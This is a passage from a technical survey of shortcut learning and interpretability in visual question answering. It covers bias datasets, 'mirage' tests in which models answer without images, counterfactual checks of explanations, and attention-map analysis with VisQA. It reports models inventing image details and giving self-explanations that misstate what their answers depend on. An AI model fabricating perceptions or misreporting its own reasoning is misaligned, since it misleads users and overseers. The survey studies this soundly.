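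Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, counted such regularities in the first VQA dataset. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%, partly because people looked at the photo while they wrote the questions and so mostly asked about things in it.

### Datasets built to expose shortcuts

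Several groups responded with new datasets. The scores below are for models from 2016 to 2021 and are now outdated, but the dataset designs are still instructive.

Goyal and colleagues built VQAv2 from pairs of similar photos that have different answers to the same question. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer for both photos and gets at least one wrong. To make the pairs, workers looked at the 24 photos most similar to the original and picked one for which the question still made sense but the answer changed. They found none for 22% of questions. The colour of bananas was among the difficult cases, so the dataset lacks pairs for some of the strongest regularities. The winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge, trained on the original data, scored 60.4% on the original questions and 54.2% on the balanced ones. Training on the balanced data raised its balanced score to 59.1%. A model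 without access to the images still reached 43.0%.

*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) introduced VQA-CP, which makes the usual answers from training wrong at test time. Questions that share both their opening words and their answer all go into the same set, either training or test. In the first version, the most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. The winner of the 2016 VQA challenge dropped from 59.7% accuracy on VQAv2 to 36.3% on its VQA-CP version.

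Researchers then designed methods to raise this score, but Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) showed in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that random guessing could beat them on some questions. Their guessing method inverts the training frequencies. If 90% of the training answers to some type of question are "yes" and 10% are "no", the method guesses "no" 90% of the time. It got 83% on yes/no questions and 49% on number questions, while the best published methods in their comparison got 73% and 31%. It got almost none of the remaining questions right because they have too many possible answers. VQA-CP also has no validation set, so most researchers had tuned their methods on the test set, which favours any method that happens to invert the frequencies. Teney and colleagues recommend judging methods only on questions whose answers are neither yes/no nor numbers, and also testing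 the same trained model on ordinary data.

Hudson and Manning (2019), in *GQA*, criticized VQA-CP for a different reason. They argued that an educated guess is a legitimate strategy when nothing better is available, and that it may be unfair to penalize a model for learning true facts about the world. They preferred to make guessing less effective. Their dataset starts from scene graphs, which list the objects in a photo, their attributes (such as "red") and the relations between them (such as "on"). Software turns these into questions, each with a program of the steps that should lead to the answer. The program for "What color is the apple on the white table?" selects the tables, keeps the white one, finds the apple on it and returns its colour. The programs let them even out the answers within each kind of question, and they reduced the dataset from 22 million questions to 1.7 million.

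The programs also show which answers follow from others. A model that answers "red" to the apple question should answer "yes" to "Is the apple red?" If it answers "no", that is evidence that something is wrong, even if nobody knows the true colour. Consistent answers don't show that the model carried out the program's steps, though. A network that received only the questions still scored 42.1% on GQA, compared with 54.1% for strong VQA models and 89.3% for people.

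*Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) introduces GQA-OOD, which keeps GQA's training set unchanged and splits the test questions by how rare the answer is within its group of similar questions. An answer counts as rare if it occurs at most 1.2 times as often as the average answer in its group. Suppose a group has 100 questions about the colour of roses, with "red" correct for 70 and four other colours sharing the remaining 30. The average is 20, so the cut-off is 24 and every answer except "red" is rare.

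LXMERT scored 57.7% on common answers and 49.8% on rare ones, though a model that received the annotated objects instead of a detector's output showed almost no gap. One method raised the score of Anderson and colleagues' bottom-up attention model from 40.1% to 52.0% on VQA-CP, but lowered its accuracy on rare answers in GQA-OOD from 42.1% to 32.2%. Kervadec and colleagues treat a correct rare answer as a sign that the model "reasons". That is too generous, because a correct rare answer rules out only one shortcut, giving the most common answer. A model could still get "blue" from something else in the photo that tends to appear with blue roses.

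### Taking the image away

Another test is to remove the image altogether, as Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did in *Mirage* with then-current commercial models. Their test set, Phantom-0, has 200 questions in 20 categories and no images. One question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" A model shows what they call a mirage if it answers without mentioning the missing image or expressing uncertainty. GPT-5, one of the tested models, also judged the responses.

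When asked about an image that had not been provided, all the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described it as if they could see it more than 60% of the time on average. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most of them. The models invented specific details, such as a Texas license plate number from Gemini 3 Pro. For the same nonexistent tissue slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. In 200 repetitions for each of five kinds of medical image, Gemini 3 Pro named a disease more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis. The prompt said that an image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, which makes this outcome more likely. The chat apps noticed missing images more often than the programming interfaces did, but stating that there was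 one attachment seemed to remove the difference.

Mirages would matter less if the answers were usually wrong. Asadi and colleagues therefore ran four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) on six benchmarks with and without the images or video, and defined

$$\text{mirage score}=\frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} .$$

The models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end. The six benchmarks include MMMU-Pro, a general benchmark, even though its creators had already removed questions that text-only models could solve.

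These ratios are easy to overinterpret because they don't subtract the accuracy expected from chance. The questions used here from VQA-RAD, one of the medical benchmarks, are all yes/no, so a model that scored 70% with images would get a mirage score of 71% by guessing at random without them. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 answered 47.9% of the four-option questions correctly without images and 76.0% with them, a mirage score of 63%. Subtracting the 25% expected by chance from both numbers lowers the ratio to 45%, which is still high for a test of visual understanding.

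Asadi and colleagues also write that accuracy without images was always higher than the gain from adding them. Their counts contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro on two benchmarks. On one of them, MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, the model correctly answered 335 of 1,042 questions (32.1%) without the images and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points.

Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with three billion parameters and no image input, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On the benchmark's private test set, the model outperformed all the frontier models and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. The questions and answer options must therefore contain strong clues to the right answer. The result doesn't show whether the larger models use the X-rays, and the comparison with radiologists isn't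 quite fair, since the small model had been trained on 100,000 examples of how this benchmark words its right and wrong options.

### Guessing, and cleaning up the benchmarks

To find questions that don't need the image, people who build benchmarks often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without telling the model. When told to guess, GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without being told in 23 of 30 subject categories, and better when told to guess in 5. So a filter based on explicit guessing will miss some questions that a model can answer without the image.

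They suggest that the model has two modes of operation, and that in the "mirage" mode it exploits hidden patterns that it doesn't use when guessing. The drop in accuracy is real, but they acknowledge that this explanation is a conjecture. The extra instruction may simply make the model more cautious, and the answers alone can't show which explanation is right.

Their remedy, B-Clean, runs every model under comparison without images and removes each question that at least one of them answers correctly. It then compares the models, with images, on the remaining questions. The table shows the effect for three models. The accuracies without images are calculated from the published counts.

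| Benchmark | Model | Without images (%) | With images (%) | With images, after B-Clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 67.1 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 68.2 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 41.1 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 39.1 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 52.3 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
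| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 22.1 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 23.2 |

B-Clean deleted between 74% and 77% of the questions. Gemini 3 Pro stayed in first place on every benchmark, while the other two models swapped places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM.

Many of the deleted questions probably did need the image. If every question in MicroVQA were impossible without it and the three models guessed independently among five options, at least one model would still be right on $1-0.8^3\approx 49\%$ of the questions, and B-Clean would delete those questions. B-Clean also skews the remaining set towards questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer, because it keeps only those that all three models answered wrongly without the image. This may be why GPT-5.1 scores 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing. Asadi and colleagues say the cleaned scores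 are good only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

### What follows from an unchanged answer

Suppose a model answers "yellow" to the banana question with the photo and again without it. Write $f(q,v)$ for its answer to question $q$ about image $v$, and $\varnothing$ for no image. The test has established that

$$f(q,v)=f(q,\varnothing),$$

so the model did not need the image to give this answer. It doesn't follow that the image goes unused when it is there. The model may detect the yellow in the photo when it has one and fall back on the usual colour when it doesn't.

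A third run could use a photo $v'$ of green bananas. If the answer changes to "green", the model uses the image for this question. If it is still "yellow", the model may have ignored the photo, misperceived it, or given more weight to the usual colour than to the colour it detected.

The same gap exists in the mirage scores. GPT-5.1's 47.9% on MMMU-Pro counts questions that it can answer without images, but it may well have used the images on those questions when it had them. Asadi and colleagues state that they don't claim models never use images. The output can't show whether a model used the image in a given run, so *Mirage Probes* (2026) looks for evidence in the model's internal representations.

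A changed answer is firmer evidence because it shows that the answer depends on whatever the researcher changed, but it doesn't show how the model computed the answer. For example, a researcher could ask the question from the earlier sections, "Is the knife in the top part of the photo?", about a new photo where the knife is near the top. If the answer changes from "No" to "Yes", the model might have compared heights, or it might have learned that knives in front of kitchen tiles usually hang from a rack on the wall. The paired photos in VQAv2 differ in many ways at once, so researchers can't use them to distinguish between these explanations. Moving only the knife would be a better test, and Teney and colleagues recommend building datasets from changed images and questions of this kind. Even then, the model could be using some cue that moved with the knife, such as its shadow.

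Training can change how a model responds to a missing image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports a two-stage training method that lowered the mirage rate on blank or wrong images from 45–88% to 3–18% across ten base models. Mirages on blank images disappeared, and the remaining ones involved wrong images of the right general kind. After training, the models also sometimes declined to answer questions about valid images. Declining when there is no image is safer for users, but a model that has learned to do so could still rely on shortcuts when it is given an image.

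### Asking the model to explain itself

VLMs can also describe in words how they reached an answer, but researchers have long doubted these descriptions. In *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, Ambsdorf (2022) studied a model with separate modules for answering and explaining. The explaining module received the question and the predicted answer directly, so it could write a convincing justification without drawing on what had led to the answer. The mirages show the same problem in newer models, which wrote detailed visual justifications when they had no image.

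Two studies from September 2026 experimentally test the explanations models give for their answers. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues change the evidence that a model cites (*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, 2026). In one example, the model identifies a racket and mentions its strings. An image editor replaces the strings with a solid surface, and software checks that the change is mostly confined to the right region. When the researchers repeat the question, the model gives the same answer and still mentions strings.

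A model can pass this test without changing its answer. If it recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windshield, it should still recognise the car after the headlights are removed, but its explanation should no longer cite them. A language model judges the new answer and explanation, and a case passes only if both fit the edited image.

On 300 image-question pairs covering everyday scenes, driving and spatial relations, the best of six VLMs, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 0.60 out of 1. The others scored between 0.44 and 0.57. The models were generally better at updating the answer than the explanation. The automatic scoring seems fairly reliable. Two people agreed on 88 of 100 edits, and the software matched them on 83 of those 88. However, the scores depend on the judge model, and switching to GPT-5.2 lowered Gemini's score to 0.54.

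Ding and colleagues treat a failure as evidence against an explanation, but they don't take a pass as proof that the explanation matches the model's internal process. A failure can also have more than one cause. The model that still mentions strings may never have used them, or it may have used them the first time and misperceived the edited photo.

Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, withheld a whole input instead of editing the image. They tested ten VLMs, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, both newer than the models in *Mirage*. Each model answered a question using one of two inputs. For example, it named a film's genres from the poster without the plot summary. It also said what it would answer if it had both inputs. The researchers then supplied both and compared the answers. The table gives the median share of cases in which the answer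 changed.

| Task | The two inputs | Change the models predicted (%) | Actual change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | plot summary and poster | 9.6 | 70.1 |
| Maximum flow through a network | the same network as text and as a picture | 0.0 | 34.4 |
| Driving questions | two halves of a set of six camera views | 1.8 | 28.7 |
| Whether a function is even or odd | the same function as text and as a picture | 0.0 | 7.4 |

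The actual change was larger than the predicted change in 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input. In the other two, no answers changed. The models could also flag their input as insufficient. On the film task these flags were usually correct, but they appeared in only about 14% of the cases where the answer later changed.

In the second and fourth tasks, the missing input contains no new information, so it is reasonable to predict that removing it won't change the answers. The answers changed anyway, presumably because the models read one format better than the other. This is another case where a changed answer shows that the model depends on an input but doesn't explain why.

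Some of the gap comes from the prompt, in which Javadov and colleagues told the models that repeating the current answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. When they removed this hint for two models, the median predicted change on the film task rose from 10.3% to 32.0%, still well short of the actual change. Asking for a self-report also altered some answers by itself, but the gap remained when they used the same prompt on both sides of the comparison. They ran the main tests with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off, and got much the same results when they repeated the tests with reasoning on for two small models.

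On the 55 driving questions, though, the explanations usually identified where the evidence was. Annotators had marked which camera view contained the answer, and when a model attributed its answer to one half of the views, that half included the marked view 97.3% of the time. Withholding each half in turn and checking whether the other half alone reproduced the full answer was less accurate, identifying the right half in 86.9% of the cases where it singled one out. A model can therefore identify where the relevant evidence is and still predict poorly how its own answer would change without it.

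## Checking a model through its attention maps: the VisQA study

Changing the input can show that an answer depends on the photo, but not how the model got from the photo to the answer. Attention maps are an obvious place to look for that. In 2021, Jaunet and colleagues at INSA-Lyon, École Centrale de Lyon and the telecom company Orange built VisQA, an interactive tool that displays all of a VQA model's attention maps for one photo and question. In *How Transferable are Reasoning Patterns in VQA?* (2021), Kervadec, Jaunet and others from much the same team measured the maps over a whole dataset and used the results to change how they trained the model.

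VisQA's working hypothesis is that attention maps reveal whether a model is reasoning or exploiting a shortcut. The paper defines reasoning as "algebraically manipulating words and visual objects to answer a new question", and treats it as the opposite of using spurious regularities in the training data. But a model can also fail for other reasons, such as an object missing from its input.

Testing the hypothesis also requires an independent sign of shortcut use. Jaunet and colleagues count an answer as exploiting bias if it is wrong and among the 20% most frequent answers to that kind of question, while the right answer is among the 20% least frequent. This rule misses every shortcut that gives the right answer, and those are the cases where looking inside the model would be most useful.

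### The model and the k-number

The model, tiny-LXMERT, has the same layers as LXMERT but only 4 heads per layer and 128-dimensional embeddings. It still has 136 heads, which produce about 80,000 attention weights for the knife question, with its 13 text tokens and 36 detected objects.

VisQA therefore shows each head as one coloured rectangle, and the colour depends on how concentrated the head's attention is. The measure, called the k-number, comes from a 2020 paper by Ramsauer and colleagues. Take one row of an attention map, which holds the weights that one receiving token gives to $n$ tokens, and sort the weights from largest to smallest, $a_{(1)}\ge a_{(2)}\ge\dots\ge a_{(n)}$. Then find how many are needed to reach 90% of the total,

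$$k=\min\Big\{m:\ \sum_{i=1}^{m}a_{(i)}\ge 0.9\Big\},$$

and divide by $n$. For the peaked row (0.85, 0.08, 0.04, 0.03), the first weight falls short of 0.9 and the first two add up to 0.93, so $k=2$ and the k-number is 2/4, or 50%. For the uniform row (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), three weights add up to only 0.75, so $k=4$ and the k-number is 100%. A low k-number means concentrated attention. (One figure caption in Kervadec and colleagues' paper has this the wrong way round.)

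The peaked row's k-number is as high as 50% only because the row is so short. If two tokens out of 36 held 90% of the weight, the k-number would be 5.6%. Row length also affects the colours, because VisQA's most concentrated category covers k-numbers below 12%. A row over 36 objects can spread 90% of its weight across four of them and still qualify, while a row over 13 text tokens has to put 90% on a single token. The same colour therefore means different things for heads that attend to objects and heads that attend to words.

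A head also has one k-number per row, and VisQA lets the user combine them by taking the minimum, median or maximum. Jaunet and colleagues offer the minimum and maximum because the median can hide the row the user is looking for. For example, if a head links the word "knife" to the knife in the image but spreads its attention evenly for the other 12 tokens, its median k-number is the same as that of a head with uniform attention.

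### The knife that the detector missed

In the main case study by Jaunet and colleagues, Tiny-LXMERT was asked whether the knife is in the top part of the photo and wrongly answered "Yes" with more than 95% confidence. "No" is the correct answer to 67% of similar questions, so the model didn't appear to have simply picked the most common answer. Jaunet and colleagues therefore used VisQA to look for another cause.

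They first checked the input and found that the detector had no suitable box or label for the knife. They then searched the attention heads for one that linked the word "knife" to a sensible object, but found none. One head linked the word to various objects, mostly fruit.

The list of boxes contained no knife, so no head could have made the right link, and the main problem was already visible without the maps. The maps became more informative when Jaunet and colleagues compared models. They trained an "oracle", a model with the same architecture that takes as input the objects marked by human annotators. One of its heads linked "knife" to the knife. They then used the oracle's weights as the starting point for a third model, which takes ordinary detector output. In that model, a head in the same layer linked "knife" to two boxes labelled "handle", which were parts of the knife. Both the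 oracle and the third model answered "No". Because heads have no fixed order, the researchers searched the whole layer in each model instead of comparing heads by number.

The handle link plausibly explains the third model's answer, but "No" is also the more common answer, so the model could have answered correctly without the handles. Deleting the two boxes and asking again would test this directly. Jaunet and colleagues call the link between word and object necessary but not sufficient for a correct answer. It isn't sufficient because an attention map doesn't contain the object's height. It may not be necessary either, at least in the row for the word "knife". The model computes its answer from the special token at the start of the question, and that token could pick up the word's meaning in an earlier layer and then take information directly from the knife object.

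### What the oracle's accuracy means

On questions with rare answers, the oracle reached about 80% accuracy and the standard model about 20%. The 20% probably applies only to the very rarest answers, at one end of a curve that Kervadec and colleagues plot. Across all the rare answers in GQA-OOD, their standard models scored between 42.9% and 47.5%. The oracle's accuracy also depended much less on how rare the answer was. Kervadec and colleagues conclude that the oracle is closer to real reasoning, though they admit they have no formal proof of this. They also conclude that errors in vision are the main obstacle to VQA models learning to reason.

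The accuracy figures are weak evidence for either conclusion. Software generated GQA's questions from the same annotations that the oracle receives. The oracle's input gives each object's true category and, in the version used for the third model, its attributes. If the question is about the colour of an apple, the colour may already be in the input. When a detector misses the relevant object, the best strategy is to guess a common answer, so even a model that reasoned perfectly over the detector's output would do worse on rare answers.

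Another of their experiments helps separate the two explanations. Without retraining the oracle, they replaced its annotated categories with the detector's predictions. Its score on GQA's validation set fell from 91.5% to 58.8%, slightly below the standard model's 61.7%. Because its weights had not changed, it still had whatever it had learned about reasoning, so most of its advantage came from better input. The drop is somewhat exaggerated, since the oracle was not trained on inputs with detector errors.

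### Attention by type of question

Kervadec and colleagues compared the k-numbers of the oracle's heads across 54 of the operations that GQA's questions require, such as choosing between two colours or verifying a size. Some heads had attention that was concentrated for nearly all inputs, and others had nearly uniform attention. A third group, which the researchers call "bimorph", had concentrated attention for some inputs and uniform attention for others.

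Four of these bimorph heads are in the third layer of cross-attention from objects to words. When the question asked the model to choose a colour, attention became concentrated in the first, second and fourth heads and uniform in the third. Most questions that offer a choice led to concentrated attention in some heads. Those about general properties of the scene, such as the weather, led to nearly uniform attention, which makes sense if the evidence is spread over the whole photo.

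The difference between the two sides of the model was larger. Heads that update words changed their behaviour with the type of question, while most heads that update objects had nearly uniform attention regardless of the question.

To compare the oracle with the standard model, Kervadec and colleagues represented each model's response to an input as 80 numbers, the median k-numbers of the heads in the cross-modal layers. They then plotted the responses on a two-dimensional map that places similar ones close together. Related operations formed clusters for the oracle but were much more mixed for the standard model. On a poster about the study, they describe the standard model's heads as mostly uniform.

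The VisQA study interprets the clusters as evidence that the oracle adapts its reasoning to the task. A simpler explanation is that the heads may respond to wording, since GQA builds its questions from templates and questions with the same operation are worded similarly. Wording can't fully explain the clusters, because the standard model receives the same questions and its clusters are weaker. But the oracle's clear categories might make its attention sharper and more regular without changing the kind of computation it performs.

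A k-number also doesn't show which tokens get the weight. Kervadec and colleagues point out that a head can have the same low k-number for two inputs and attend to different objects in each. In the knife example, a head that links the word "knife" to the fruit bowl can have the same k-number as one that links it to the knife.

### Replacing heads with averages

VisQA lets users "prune" a head to test whether it matters which tokens the head attends to. Pruning here means making the head give every token the same weight, rather than removing it as the term usually implies. The head then outputs a plain average of the values.

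In the invented example from the first section, the word "knife" received $(0.67, 0.29)$ from three objects, where the first number indicates a knife and the second its height. After pruning, it would receive

$$\tfrac13\big[(1,0.2)+(0,0.3)+(0,0.9)\big]\approx(0.33,\,0.47).$$

The first number still shows that there is a knife somewhere in the photo. The second is now the average height of all three objects, which is useless for answering the question. Pruning therefore removes the selection of particular objects but leaves some information about the whole scene.

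For each type of head, Kervadec and colleagues pruned all the oracle's heads of that type and measured accuracy on GQA's validation set. The head counts in the table follow from the model's architecture.

| Pruned heads | Pass information | Number of heads | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0 | 91.5 |
| language | from words to words | 56 | 37.9 |
| vision | from objects to objects | 40 | 91.4 |
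| vision-to-language | from objects to words | 20 | 52.8 |
| language-to-vision | from words to objects | 20 | 68.1 |

In their summary, they write that pruning the vision and language-to-vision heads has hardly any effect. This is true of the vision heads, since pruning all 40 lowers accuracy by only 0.1 points. But in the table, accuracy falls by 23.4 points when the language-to-vision heads are pruned. Mixed-up columns can't explain the discrepancy, because only one of the four results is close to 91.5%. Unless the table has a misprint, the summary is wrong about the language-to-vision heads.

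The paper's main conclusion from this experiment is that most of the reasoning takes place in the word embeddings, which collect information from the objects. The results for the vision heads support this, since even for a question about two objects, the model apparently doesn't need selective attention between them. This may be because the model can collect and compare both positions in the word embeddings. But the language-to-vision result suggests that much also depends on which words pass information to which objects. The drops for different types aren't directly comparable, though, because the groups differ in size.

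The same result raises doubts about the k-number. Kervadec and colleagues expected that heads with nearly uniform attention could be replaced by averages with little loss of performance. Most language-to-vision heads looked nearly uniform, but averaging them hurt performance. The medians may not have reflected a few rows or inputs where selective attention mattered. Later studies have tested more directly whether sharp attention indicates an important head.

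One of the VisQA cases also suggests that language-to-vision heads matter. The question was "Is the person wearing shorts?" A head in the first language-to-vision layer linked the word "shorts" to the object "shorts", and "person" to objects such as "woman" and "leg". Pruning the four heads in that layer changed the answer from "Yes", which was correct but rare for this kind of question, to "No", the most frequent answer. It also made the vision-to-language heads that followed less focused.

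Kervadec and colleagues also pruned random sets of heads in the cross-modal layers. The oracle's accuracy on questions that involve "choose" or "filter" operations held up until they had pruned a large share of the heads, while accuracy on "verify" and "and" questions fell early. In the standard model, the effect of pruning did not clearly differ by question type.

### Passing the oracle's weights to an ordinary model

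The oracle can't answer questions about new photos because it needs human annotations. The third model in the knife example was an attempt to keep what the oracle had learned. It used oracle transfer, in which a new model starts from the oracle's weights but takes objects from a detector. The layers that process only objects start from random weights, because detected objects are a different kind of input. The model can then go through LXMERT's usual pretraining on images and text before the final training on questions.

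The table compares the results with and without that pretraining. No model in it uses annotations at test time.

| Training | GQA-OOD, rare answers (%) | GQA-OOD, common answers (%) | GQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42.9 | 49.5 | 52.4 |
| Oracle transfer | 48.5 | 55.5 | 56.8 |
| Pretraining | 47.5 | 54.7 | 56.8 |
| Pretraining and oracle transfer | 48.3 | 55.2 | 57.8 |

Transfer added 4.4 points on GQA and 5.6 on rare answers without pretraining, compared with 1.0 and 0.8 with pretraining. These gains are better evidence than the oracle's own accuracy because the models being compared receive the same detector output and differ only in their training. They show that standard training had not taught the models everything they could learn from the available input. Part of the gain may come from the additional training on GQA and its annotations.

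Kervadec and colleagues argue that the gain is especially large on rare answers and that the transferred knowledge therefore concerns reasoning. Their table doesn't support this. Without pretraining, common answers gained 6.0 points, slightly more than rare ones. With pretraining, rare answers gained only 0.3 points more than common ones. They also write that pretraining alone does not help on rare answers, although it raised the score on them from 42.9% to 47.5%.

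On GQA's validation set, the full method scored 66.3%, compared with 61.7% for standard training. Retraining only the layers that process objects, with the rest of the oracle fixed, also gave 61.7%, so any gain required adapting the whole model to the detector's errors. The full method closed less than a sixth of the gap between standard training and the oracle, which scored 91.5%.

Some of the oracle's attention patterns seem to have survived the transfer. The heads from the colour example were still bimorph, though less clearly so. In another photo, the detector had labelled a fork as a knife. A head in the transferred model still linked the word "fork" to that object, as the oracle's did, while the standard model had no such link. Transfer also improved accuracy on VQAv2, which uses human-written questions, but only from 69.7% to 70.2%.

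The follow-up paper *Supervising the Transfer of Reasoning Patterns in VQA* (2021) adds a more direct training signal. During transfer, its method also trains the model on the programs that come with GQA's questions. The programs refer to annotated objects, so the method matches these objects to the detector's boxes by how much their boxes overlap.

### Six experts and six questions

Jaunet and colleagues then tested whether people outside the project could use the maps to judge a model. They recruited six experts in deep learning and trained them on the tool in sessions of about two hours. Each expert examined six photos with questions, using the model with both pretraining and oracle transfer. Without seeing the model's answers, the experts had to predict whether it would be right, what it would answer, and whether it would exploit a bias.

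They predicted whether the model's answer would be correct with 75% accuracy, and the exact answer with 61% accuracy. They judged whether the model exploited a bias with 75% accuracy, which Jaunet and colleagues compare with 50% for random guessing.

With six experts and six cases, there are at most 36 judgements per task, so 75% would be 27 of them. These judgements aren't independent, since one misleading photo could fool all six experts and lower the score by 17 points. Six cases are also too few to show how well the method works on other cases.

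The result on bias is also weak because the experts were judged against labels that came from the rule about rare and common answers, and nobody knew which computation the model had performed. An expert could do well by predicting that the model would wrongly give a common answer, without learning anything about its internal steps. The experts could also see which objects the detector had missed, which is a good clue that the model will fail. A second group given the boxes but no attention maps would have shown how much the maps contributed.

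For comparison, Jaunet and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, in which people predicted a VQA model's behaviour under different conditions. Participants who saw attention drawn over the image scored about 75% when predicting whether the model would be correct and 51% when predicting its exact answer. An earlier draft of the VisQA paper describes that study as a negative result. Jaunet and colleagues drew a more hopeful conclusion from a score of 75% in their own study, and in the final version they caution that the two results can't be compared directly.

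### "Both knives and pizzas"

The sessions also produced hypotheses that the researchers could test by pruning. For example, the model answered "yes" to "Are there both knives and pizzas in this image?" although the photo had no knives. It correctly answered "no" when asked only about knives, and when pizzas came first in the question. Its answer seemed to depend only on the item after "and".

In the maps, "and" received little attention, while "both" received concentrated attention in 19 heads that pass information between words. When these heads were pruned, the model answered "no" in either order. Jaunet and colleagues then tried the change on all 34 questions in their evaluation set that contain "and". Accuracy rose from 62% to 76%, and from 64% to 74% when they swapped the words on either side of "and".

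On 34 questions, the first of these gains is about five more correct answers, from 21 to 26, and the second is about three. Even if no other answers changed, deciding each of those five by coin toss would move them all in the same direction one time in 16. The researchers had also chosen the heads by studying one such question. Pruning 19 other language heads would have helped show whether these heads were special or whether pruning any 19 language heads makes the model say "no" more often. Still, this is the most convincing use of the tool, because an observation in the maps led to a specific intervention that the researchers could try on other questions.

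Pruning gave a less clear result for a photo of a woman with a hair dryer. Asked what she was holding, the model answered "remote control", which is not among the ten most common answers to that question. The detector had missed the hair dryer. Several heads linked "holding" and "woman" to boxes labelled "television" and "knob", which could have suggested a remote control. Pruning these heads changed the answer to "cell phone", which is more common but also wrong. The heads evidently influenced the answer, but the change doesn't show that they did so because they linked those words to the television and the knob.

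Jaunet and colleagues say that a single case can't confirm or refute a hypothesis and can only provide cues for statistical tests outside the tool. For example, their knife and hair dryer cases both looked at first like reasoning failures or shortcuts, but in each the detector had missed the object the question was about.

VisQA also depends on a short list of labelled objects. Jaunet and colleagues said that it did not yet work for models that start from pixels, because there would be too many image tokens to display. They suggested grouping the tokens into regions. This would make the maps smaller, but the regions would still have no labels.

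Even for tiny-LXMERT, the experts found it hard to tell which of the 136 heads had much influence on the answer. They suggested using gradients to calculate how much the output would change with a small change in a statistic of each head, such as its k-number.

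## Scoring how much each part of the input mattered

Attribution methods combine heads, and often layers, to calculate one score for each word, object or patch, where a tool like VisQA would show many separate maps. The score is meant to measure how much that part of the input mattered to a particular answer. People usually see the scores as a heat map over the photo.

### What a single attention map leaves out

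The simplest score is raw attention, the last-layer attention weights from the answer token to the other tokens. VisQA's hypothesis that attention maps reveal reasoning relies on such weights, but an attention map omits the value vectors.

Suppose an attention head gives weight 0.9 to a patch of bare wall with value $(0.01, 0.01)$ and weight 0.1 to a knife with value $(1, 0.2)$. Its output is $(0.109, 0.029)$. The knife contributes 92% of the first component, but a heat map of the weights would highlight the wall. Even a large contribution to the head's output may not affect the answer if later layers don't use it, or it may lower the answer's logit.

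Layers also mix information between tokens. By the tenth layer, the embedding at the word "knife" may contain information from the knife in the photo, the fruit bowl or the rest of the question. A large attention weight on that word doesn't show which of these the head passed on.

### The "Attention is not Explanation" dispute

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of importance and whether different weights would change the prediction. Their main models processed text with a recurrent network, which carries information from word to word, followed by a single layer of attention.

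The first test compared the ranking of words by attention with the ranking by gradient, which measures how much the output responds to a small change in each word. In a recurrent network, the rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) was about 0.4 on sentences from film reviews and 0.20 on questions about news articles. In a simpler network without the recurrent part, it was 0.69 and 0.48. The simpler network doesn't mix words before attention, so mixing probably causes much of the disagreement. This suggests that the rankings would also disagree in transformers, which mix tokens in every layer.

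They then changed the attention weights directly. One model rated a film review as negative with most of its attention on "waste". A very different set of attention weights, with the highest weight on "was", gave essentially the same output.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but not this second argument. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Some of the tasks also hardly needed attention; on one news dataset, a model scored 0.960 with uniform weights and 0.964 with trained ones. For their own test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights. These weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had, and usually worked less well than the originals when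 used to guide a simple network that processed each word alone. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with uniform ones and 0.700 with the imitating model's. On one of the two medical datasets, though, the imitating model's weights did just as well as the originals.

They conclude that attention can provide an explanation without being the only one. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method failed to produce different weights for question answering, so the weak correlation with other measures is the more serious finding for VQA.

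### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout in 2020 to account for mixing between layers. It works as follows:

1. In each layer $l$, average the attention maps of all heads to get $A^{(l)}$.
2. Average the result with the identity matrix, $\hat A^{(l)}=\tfrac12(A^{(l)}+I)$, because each layer adds its output to the existing embedding.
3. Multiply the matrices through the layers, $R=\hat A^{(L)}\cdots\hat A^{(2)}\hat A^{(1)}$, and take the answer token's row.

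Take a one-stream model with two layers and three tokens: the answer token, the word "knife" and the knife object. The attention weights, with invented numbers, are:

| Layer and receiving token | Answer token | Word | Object |
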